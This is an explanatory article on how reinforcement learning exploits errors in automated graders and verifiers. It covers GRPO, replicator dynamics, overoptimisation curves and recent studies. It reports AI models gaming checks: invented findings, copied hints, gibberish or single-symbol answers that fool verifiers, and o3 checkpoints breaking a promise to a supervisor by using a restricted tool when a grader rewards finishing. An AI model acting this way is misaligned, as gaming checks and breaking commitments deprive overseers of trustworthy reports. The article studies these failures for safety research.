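# Why training exploits imperfect checks, and how checking for a reward differs from checking for an audit

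## What is a verifier, and what makes a task hard to check?

A verifier is anything that judges the output of an AI system, such as a suite of tests for a computer program, a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria), a human rater, or a second AI model that reads the work and scores it. AI developers rely heavily on verifiers because modern systems produce far more text and code than people can read. They use some verdicts to train the model and others only to learn what it is like. Every practical verifier makes mistakes, and an error rate that is acceptable for learning about a model may be far too high for training it.

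### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that turns prompts into probabilities. In each round of training, the policy produces several outputs and a verifier scores them. The score is the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) so that outputs with high rewards become more probable and outputs with low rewards become less probable. After many rounds, the policy can write things that it would almost never have written at the start. This method is convenient because nobody has to supply a correct answer to imitate, but the reward is the only information about quality that the training receives.

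Suppose a developer wants a model to write literature reviews, each summarizing in several pages what published studies have found on a question. A second language model, the grader, uses a rubric to score every review from 0 to 10 on whether it covers the main studies, attributes its claims and reads clearly. The grader costs a few cents per review and does not read the studies. An expert in the field could read them and would notice if a review reported a benefit where the study found none, but checking one review this way takes most of a day. So the grader scores every review, and the expert checks a few closely.

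How does a score of 8 become a change in the model? One widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. GRPO compares each output only with other outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four reviews on one question and the grader gives them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6. Subtracting it from each reward leaves +2, 0, 0 and −2, and these are the advantages of the four reviews. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

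A_i = r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

The original version of GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 1.41, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm then makes the wording of the first review more probable and the wording of the fourth less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. The middle two have no effect. Limits on the size of each step keep the policy from changing too much at once.

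Because the mean is subtracted, a grader that scores every review three points too high does no harm. Errors do harm when they differ between outputs for the same prompt. If the 8 went to a review with an invented finding, because the invention made it look more complete, training makes that sort of review more likely. When all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The division, which some later versions leave out, magnifies small differences, so scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. When four reviews are nearly equal, a random grading error of a tenth of a point can therefore affect the advantages as much as a two-point difference.

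### How a verifier can be wrong

Many verifiers give only a pass or a fail, and a developer can turn any score into a verdict by setting a pass mark. An accepted error is an output that the verifier passes even though it fails the developer's intended task, like the review with the invented finding. A false alarm is a good output that a check rejects or flags, such as a sound review that loses marks for omitting a heading the rubric expects. The detection rate is the chance that a check catches an error in an output it examines.

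Overall accuracy mixes these quantities together and can make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose that 100 reviews out of 1,000 misreport a study, and the grader fails 60 of those 100 along with 18 of the 900 sound ones. It is correct on 942 reviews, an accuracy of 94%, but its detection rate is only 60%. The accuracy is high mainly because most of the reviews are sound. If the policy wrote 500 bad reviews instead of 100, the same grader with the same detection rate would be right 79% of the time.

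Even verifiers that look purely mechanical make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software tasks in which tests check whether a model's code works, and AI companies adopted it as a standard measure after its release in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some tests were too narrow and others too wide, along with evidence that the tasks had leaked into models' training data. A test that is too narrow raises a false alarm by failing correct code, because it requires one way of doing something that the task left open.

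In the literature-review case, the grader is the weak verifier, a cheap check that the developer runs on every output. The expert is the strong verifier, more reliable but too expensive to use on every output. Running the strong verifier on a sample of outputs is called a spot check. The expert is strong only relative to the grader, and can still misjudge a review even with a whole day to check it.

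### Why some tasks are hard to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei has turned the link between checking and training into a rule. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and very little time to check. Preparation can widen the gap: with an answer key anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with good tests a computer can mark code that a person would find tedious to read. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which depends on five conditions:

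1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the developer can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and checks them, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. "Law" is a strong word for what the essay offers, which is a pattern in past benchmarks and a reason to expect it to continue. The reason is that fast, clean checks allow many training steps with a lot of signal in each. The pattern is also partly a product of selection. Wei notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle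 to become popular, so we should expect few hard-to-check tasks among the solved benchmarks.

Tasks fail to meet these conditions for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some checks are expensive. An essay, in Wei's example, can take longer to fact-check than to write, and paying more readers would solve that. Other checks take a long time however many people work on them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general. For some tasks, people cannwrite down what makes an output good. This is often less of an obstacle than it sounds, because they may still recognise quality reliably. The most difficult tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Judges then err in the same direction, so adding more of them only strengthens their agreement on the wrong answer.

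*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) draws this last distinction. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and is about plans to hand AI safety research over to AI agents. It calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even though nobody can spell out the rule. The paper defines hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

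Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Experiments eventually corrected that mistake, but safety research often has no safe test that could do the same. Bowkis and colleagues consider two judgements in safety research hard to supervise. One is how well a model's honesty on a test predicts its honesty elsewhere. The other is how to combine evidence that is not independent, since ten reassuring papers that rest on the same assumption are much weaker evidence than ten separate findings. They also argue that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

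Some parts of a literature review are easy to check, and others are hard for different reasons. Whether a cited study exists and whether the review reports it correctly usually both have clear answers, but the second takes much more work to check. There is no precise standard for a good synthesis, and it may take years to learn whether the review led its readers to the right conclusion. If a whole field shares a mistaken view, the expert probably shares it too. Checking whether the review reports studies correctly is the most useful part for research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting on tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, because the experts' judgments can then serve as the truth to measure against. Catching a misreported study is such a task when the grader misses the error and the expert finds it.

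### A measured example: judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models judge one fuzzy kind of work, proposals for AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals. The researchers added some questions of their own, bringing the total to 45, and the same model wrote 135 new proposals in answer. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

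The first round of scores was close to useless as a standard. Two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement with researchers from outside the discussion rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements in which the researcher claimed strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

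The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs. The other models ranged down to about 41%. Guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range and the others are within it. More time to reason did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Two biases explain some of the failures. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

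The gap between 60% and 77% is hard to interpret because the human figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models judged alone. The filtering also kept the pairs people were surest about, and on the unfiltered material the researchers were poor verifiers. The labels record what experienced people prefer, with no verified answers to check them against, so if those people share a blind spot, a model that matched them perfectly would have it too.

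Models do much better when an experiment can determine the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how well they chose and interpreted experiments, which a fixed coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, which needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Wei's law predicts this contrast, but choosing between written proposals differs from running experiments in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to how easy the results are to check.

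Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that standard training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. Todd finds rapid improvement almost everywhere, but names research taste as one of the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average.

### Three uses of a check

People who can evaluate a kind of work can use the evaluation in three ways. They can train a model directly on it. As Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, they can also use it to improve a system by trial and error, without such training. Or they can use it only to learn how the model behaves.

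When a check is used as a reward, it scores outputs during training, and the training algorithm uses those scores to update the policy. In the literature-review case, the algorithm is GRPO and the scores are the grader's marks.

In refinement, the check filters or guides the output of a model that has finished its main training. The developer might have the model write five reviews and keep the highest-scoring one, or send a weak draft back with the grader's comments for the model to revise.

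In an audit, people use the result to learn about the model, not to compute its training reward. The developer runs the grader over a batch of finished reviews, asks the expert to read a few, and uses the results to decide whether the model is fit to release.

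## Why does training find the errors in a check?

A check used as a reward changes the outputs it will grade next, because each batch contains more of whatever scored well in the last one. Bad reviews that the grader overrates also become more common, as long as they appear occasionally and score above average. This can happen without any intent on the model's part or any awareness that a grader exists.

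### How a rare exploit takes over

A simplified version of the literature-review case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. At the start, 20% of the policy's reviews are honest, meaning that they report their studies correctly, and the grader passes 80% of these. Another 1% exploit the grader with invented findings that make the review look complete, and all of these pass. The other 79% are so poor that they always fail.

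Now suppose that each strategy's share of the output grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward:

dx/dt = x (r − r̄).

Here x is the share of the policy's outputs that use a given strategy, r is that strategy's average reward, r̄ is the average reward over all the policy's outputs, and t is the amount of training in arbitrary units. Biologists use this equation, called the replicator equation, to model competing types in a population. The term r − r̄ is the strategy's average advantage, as GRPO defines advantage before dividing by the standard deviation.

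The average reward at the start is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.17. Honest reviews earn 0.8 and exploiting reviews earn 1, so both are far above average and both spread at the expense of the reviews that fail. The exploiting reviews spread slightly faster. When one share is divided by the other, the average cancels out:

exploiting / honest = (0.01 / 0.20) × e^((1 − 0.8)t) = 0.05 e^(0.2t).

The two are equally common when e^(0.2t) reaches 20, at about t = 15. The table follows the whole population. Precision is the share of passing reviews that are good.

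| t | Honest | Exploiting | Failing | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 17% | 94% |
| 6 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.1% | 85% | 68% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% | near 0 | 90% | 44% |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | near 0 | 99% | 4% |

Early training improves the model. The share of honest reviews quadruples, and a developer who stopped at t = 6 would have a much better model than at the start. Once the average reward passes 0.8, an honest review earns less than average, so training suppresses it. The pass rate keeps rising during this change, so a developer couldn't detect it from the pass rate alone.

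The grader does not change between t = 0 and t = 30. It still passes 80% of honest reviews and every exploiting one. Yet its accuracy over all reviews falls from 95% to about 4%. Its detection rate over all bad reviews falls from 99% to almost nothing, because training has eliminated the bad reviews it could catch and made the ones it could not catch more common. The error rate a developer measures before training therefore depends on the policy at that time as well as on the grader.

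The exploit's starting frequency has surprisingly little effect on how long it takes to become common. If exploiting reviews began at one in a million, they would become as common as honest ones at about t = 61, so an exploit that starts ten thousand times rarer takes only four times as long. The policy does have to produce the exploit occasionally, since an output that never occurs earns no reward, but a large training run gives it many chances. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with about 500 billion parameters, describes a reinforcement learning run that generated over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would come up about a hundred times in such a run, even if training never made it more likely.

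The gap in pass rates matters much more. If the grader passed 95% of honest reviews instead of 80%, parity would come at about t = 60. If it passed all of them, the exponent would be zero and the ratio of exploiting to honest reviews would stay at one to twenty. The failing reviews would disappear, and exploiting reviews would settle at just under 5% of the output. So in this model the grader's false alarms contribute as much to the takeover as the errors it accepts, because the exploit gains on honest work only while honest work sometimes fails.

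GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed of training but not its direction. When 99% of reviews pass, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so in large groups the exploit gains on honest reviews about ten times as fast as the simple rule implies.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The literature-review grader is hackable in this sense. A policy that writes only honest reviews has the higher true reward but passes 80% of the time, while one that writes only exploiting reviews passes 100% of the time.

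Very few proxies are unhackable under this definition. Even a grader that passed every honest review would give a higher average score to a policy that always exploits it than to one that writes honest reviews nine times out of ten and fails otherwise. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that can choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. Hackability is therefore a weak warning. It means that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

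In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training makes that move. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automated pass-or-fail checks. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and passes every correct output, and they treat training as a smooth climb in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. They call an incorrect output that the verifier passes a hack.

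Let p be the share of outputs that pass, and q the share of passing outputs that are hacks. Correct outputs then make up p(1 − q) of everything the policy writes. Training changes this quantity in two ways. A higher pass rate adds correct outputs, at the rate (1 − q) × (growth of p). A higher hacked share replaces correct outputs with hacks, at the rate p × (growth of q). Reward rises while correctness falls at the moments when

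p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p).

Suppose 80% of outputs pass and 30% of those are hacks, so 56% of all outputs are correct. A little later, 82% pass and 33% of those are hacks. The higher pass rate adds about 1.4 percentage points of correct outputs, but the larger share of hacks removes about 2.5, so correctness falls to about 55% while the reward rises. If the share of hacks had risen only to 31%, correctness would have risen too. A model can therefore improve while its share of hacks grows, as in the first few units of the running example.

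### What shared parameters add

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier passes every correct output, so correct outputs and hacks earn the same reward. Under the simple growth rule, the ratio of hacks to correct outputs would therefore never change. Any growth in hacking relative to correct outputs in their analysis must come from something the simple rule leaves out.

The simple rule leaves out the model's weights. A language model has no separate dial for each strategy. The same weights produce every output, so an update that makes one kind of review more likely also changes the chances of the others. For each group of outputs there is a direction in which changing the weights raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct outputs, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct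 outputs, which grew at a steady 0.2 in the running example, now grows at the rate

p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

They call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It compares the weight change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones with the weight change that favours hacks over correct outputs. If these point in similar directions, leakage is positive, and learning to do the task better also teaches the model to hack. Suppose that passing reviews, whether accurate or invented, are fuller and more confident than failing ones. As the policy learns to write confidently, reviews with invented findings might become more likely even faster than accurate ones do. Leakage can also be negative, and then learning the task works against the hack.

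The second term is hack bias. The verifier rewards all passing outputs equally, so hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of those outputs. The larger that share, the more the update favours whatever distinguishes hacks from correct work. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q as long as the directions stay the same. This creates a feedback loop in which more hacks among the samples lead to updates that favour hacks. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks both effects when almost everything passes or almost everything fails, because the verifier then gives little information to learn from.

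The paper's appendix gives an example small enough to solve by hand, with one prompt and three possible outputs: one correct, one hack, and one that the verifier rejects. Each output has its own adjustable number, and the policy turns the three numbers into probabilities. Leakage here is −1 and the squared distance between s_H and s_G is 2, so the bracket equals 2q − 1. The hack therefore gains on the correct output when it makes up more than half of what passes, and loses ground when it makes up less than half. Both earn the same reward, but the one the policy produces more often gets reinforced more often, so its lead grows.

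In a real network, the directions change during training, and so does the tipping point. Moya and colleagues simulated this with contextual bandits, learning problems in which separate decisions each earn an immediate reward. They varied the initial share of hacks among accepted outputs. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then declined. At 50%, it fell throughout the recorded period. Only the initial share differed between the three cases, and the verifier was equally unable to detect hacks in all of them.

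They also ran the experiment on a language model. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a mixture of demonstrations: 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, and 2.2% of the answers were correct.

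If hacks and correct answers had stayed in the equal proportions of the demonstrations, about half of the accepted answers would have been right, but only 2.2% were. This drop is much too large for the simple rule to explain if the rule is applied to correct answers and hacks, which earn the same reward. It is easier to explain if the rule is applied to habits. A small model that tries to work out the answer from the rules will sometimes get the last two digits wrong and fail, while a model that copies the hint cannot fail. Working honestly may therefore have had the lower pass rate, even though this verifier never rejected a correct answer. If so, a check with no false alarms can still favour an exploit whenever the honest method is harder to carry out. The experiment was not designed to separate this explanation from others.

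The researchers planted the hint, demonstrated the hack and used a tiny model, so the run doesn't show how often such collapses happen in practice. It does show how far a collapse can go without affecting the reward. A developer watching only the pass rate would have seen a nearly perfect run, and Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verifier's verdicts alone could have detected the collapse.

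### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found the same rise and fall in earlier experiments on reward models, which learn to predict human preferences (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Measuring the harm from an imperfect reward normally requires many new human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

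They plotted the gold score against the distance d that the policy had moved from its starting point. The distance is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Two methods of optimisation gave curves of different shapes:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data for each method. Roughly, α reflects how much optimizing for the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. It changes no weights, but it still selects for the proxy's errors.

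The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. In both cases, the proxy score continues to rise well beyond the peak.

Light selection is usually safe because it moves a policy only a short distance. Keeping the best of n outputs produces a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.81 for n = 5 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The corresponding values of d are 0.9 and 2.4. Selection moves a policy slowly because it has to generate every candidate anew, while reinforcement learning builds each step on the one before and can move the policy much further.

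Gao and colleagues found that with larger proxies, and with proxies trained on more data, the gold score rose higher before it began to fall. The constants in the fitted curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which raised hopes of predicting the turning point in advance. But such a prediction needs a gold standard to fit the curve to, and nobody has one for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The gold model was also a learned model rather than a true measure of quality, so the curves show how two learned models diverge.

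### From exploiting an error to aiming at the grader

All the exploits described so far are habits. A policy can learn to copy a hint or invent a finding just because similar outputs earned reward in the past. It can also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader probably rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped is hacking out of habit and may have no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to earn the reward.

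That possibility makes reward-seeking hard to measure. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that cares about the task behaves the same as one that aims at the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The authors work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks.

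The researchers write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, and use them to train two copies of the same model. One copy's documents describe a world where the grader rewards a particular style of code, such as compact list-building expressions, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses the compact style than the second does. A model that writes in the grader's preferred style in both worlds has a large positive gap, and one that writes in the users' preferred style has a negative gap.

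Each part of this design avoids a problem that simpler designs have. If the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and adjust its behaviour. If the documents described only the grader, a model trying to please users might conclude that users liked the compact style too, and adopt it for them rather than for the grader. In early trials this happened often enough to spoil the measurement. Giving the grader and the users conflicting preferences removes the ambiguity. The documents also describe only what people and graders prefer, never what AI models do, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

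To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified the party each time. They also tested a version of the same model that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating only weakly.

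The main results come from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the grader gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would have changed those gaps too.

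In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete the task without the tool. The documents described one world in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another in which the roles were reversed. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first world and 9% in the second. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of the belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

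The untreated late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, while instilling the opposite belief changed its behavior a great deal. One would expect this if the checkpoint had already been acting as though finishing the task was rewarded, though the paper does not establish that. The early checkpoint instead became more honest with either belief. The researchers suspect that documents about promises and honesty made both more salient.

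Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this change. On the researchers' own tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one explicit case, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But a model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and the comparison between copies detects those cases too.

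The evidence for the claim about training has limits. It comes from one run, the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varies between evaluations. The documents did not always instil the new beliefs, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled them. Højmark and colleagues also say they cannot rule out some unnoticed feature of the documents that favoured one party. Such a feature would less easily explain the difference between early and late checkpoints, since both were given the same kinds of documents.

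### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The growth rule suggests why training might select for such a general strategy. Suppose that each of ten types of task has its own exploit, which earns 0.2 more than honest work, and that the model learns each exploit separately. Guessing what the grader wants earns the same 0.2 more on every type. If the developer trains on one type for 30 units of time, that type's exploit and the general strategy both grow by a factor of e^6, about 400, relative to honest work. If the developer splits the 30 units evenly over all ten types, each exploit gets only three units and grows by a factor of 1.8, while the general strategy gets all 30 and still grows by a factor of about 400.

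Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

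The prediction is incomplete, because varied training also favours useful skills such as arithmetic and careful reading, which help on many kinds of tasks. The outcome depends on which general strategy earns more reward and how easily the model can learn each one. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because the researchers compared stages of one training run and did not vary how diverse the training was.

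If the prediction holds, it undermines the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from its training tasks, which is to add tasks where the wrong lesson and the right one lead to different behaviour. This remedy works against habits such as copying a hint or inventing a finding, because those habits fail on the new tasks. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the new tasks reward will pass them, and each pass will reinforce its general strategy.

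## What happens when graders of open-ended work become rewards?

Most experiments on this question follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's overoptimisation study. A grader supplies the reward, and a better judge that is not used in training also scores the policy. If the reward rises while the judge's score falls or stops improving, researchers call the result reward hacking. They also use the term for the behaviour that such training teaches. The design requires a reliable judge, so many of the experiments use tasks that are easier to check than a literature review.

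### A more accurate verifier that was easier to hack

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) studied verifiers on maths problems with known answers, where the verifier only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches the key. Verifiers that use hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones, for example because the policy wrote "180 minutes" and the key had "3 hours". They rejected correct answers more often as the models writing the answers became more capable.

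A language model can recognise such equivalents, so the researchers built a hybrid checker. The rules check every answer first, and a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks the answers they reject. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each checker, using GRPO. Its best average score on six maths benchmarks was 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model for verification and tested it on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. It recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it passed were correct, up from 68%. But the policy trained with this improved verifier peaked at 55.6%, hardly higher than with the rules alone.

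To find out why, they had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about 450 rounds of training, the reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's score eventually fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to pass by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long run of gibberish.

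The researchers also attacked the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning raised the small model's acceptance rate for misleading prefixes from 21.7% to 35.0%, and for empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. It lowered the rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, although gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy found. An average over prepared attacks is a poor guide here, because the policy can exploit a verifier with a single string that works.

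The original small model accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy trained against it never used the exploit. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. Another possible explanation, under the growth rule, is that no exploit passed often enough to beat honest work.

Another trained verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, was even more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier and accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of worthless answer. When Huang and colleagues used it as a reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It gives a verdict immediately, while the fine-tuned verifier writes out its reasoning first. They argue that a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. This is plausible, but the two verifiers also differ in size and training data. The experiment shows more firmly that accuracy on a fixed set of answers did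 not predict which verifier would be exploited during training.

### What a better grader fixes, and what it leaves

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. The grader marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met.

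The researchers ran the training in each field with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a better one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the independent measure. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credit, to isolate what the model was learning from training. Every 25 rounds, they took the criteria that the grader now marked as met but had not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel judges reject. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

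With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for things the panel could not find in the answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure has a different denominator, but it is the one a developer would probably have checked when choosing a grader. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

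Results on an outside benchmark matched the panel's results for GPT-4o-mini. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation when GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

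Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36% of cases, a criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In a literature review, this would be a criterion that asks for the size of an effect and the population studied, credited to a review that gives only the size.
- In 35%, the grader treated something the answer left unstated as though it were there.
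- In 29%, the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The cheaper grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the better one, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of both graders' totals, and those shares hardly changed during training.

The researchers also tried to detect the turning point without using a panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Because the measure uses the policy's own probabilities, it does not conflict with Moya and colleagues' proof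 about verdicts alone. The evidence is still only a correlation, from one training run per setting.

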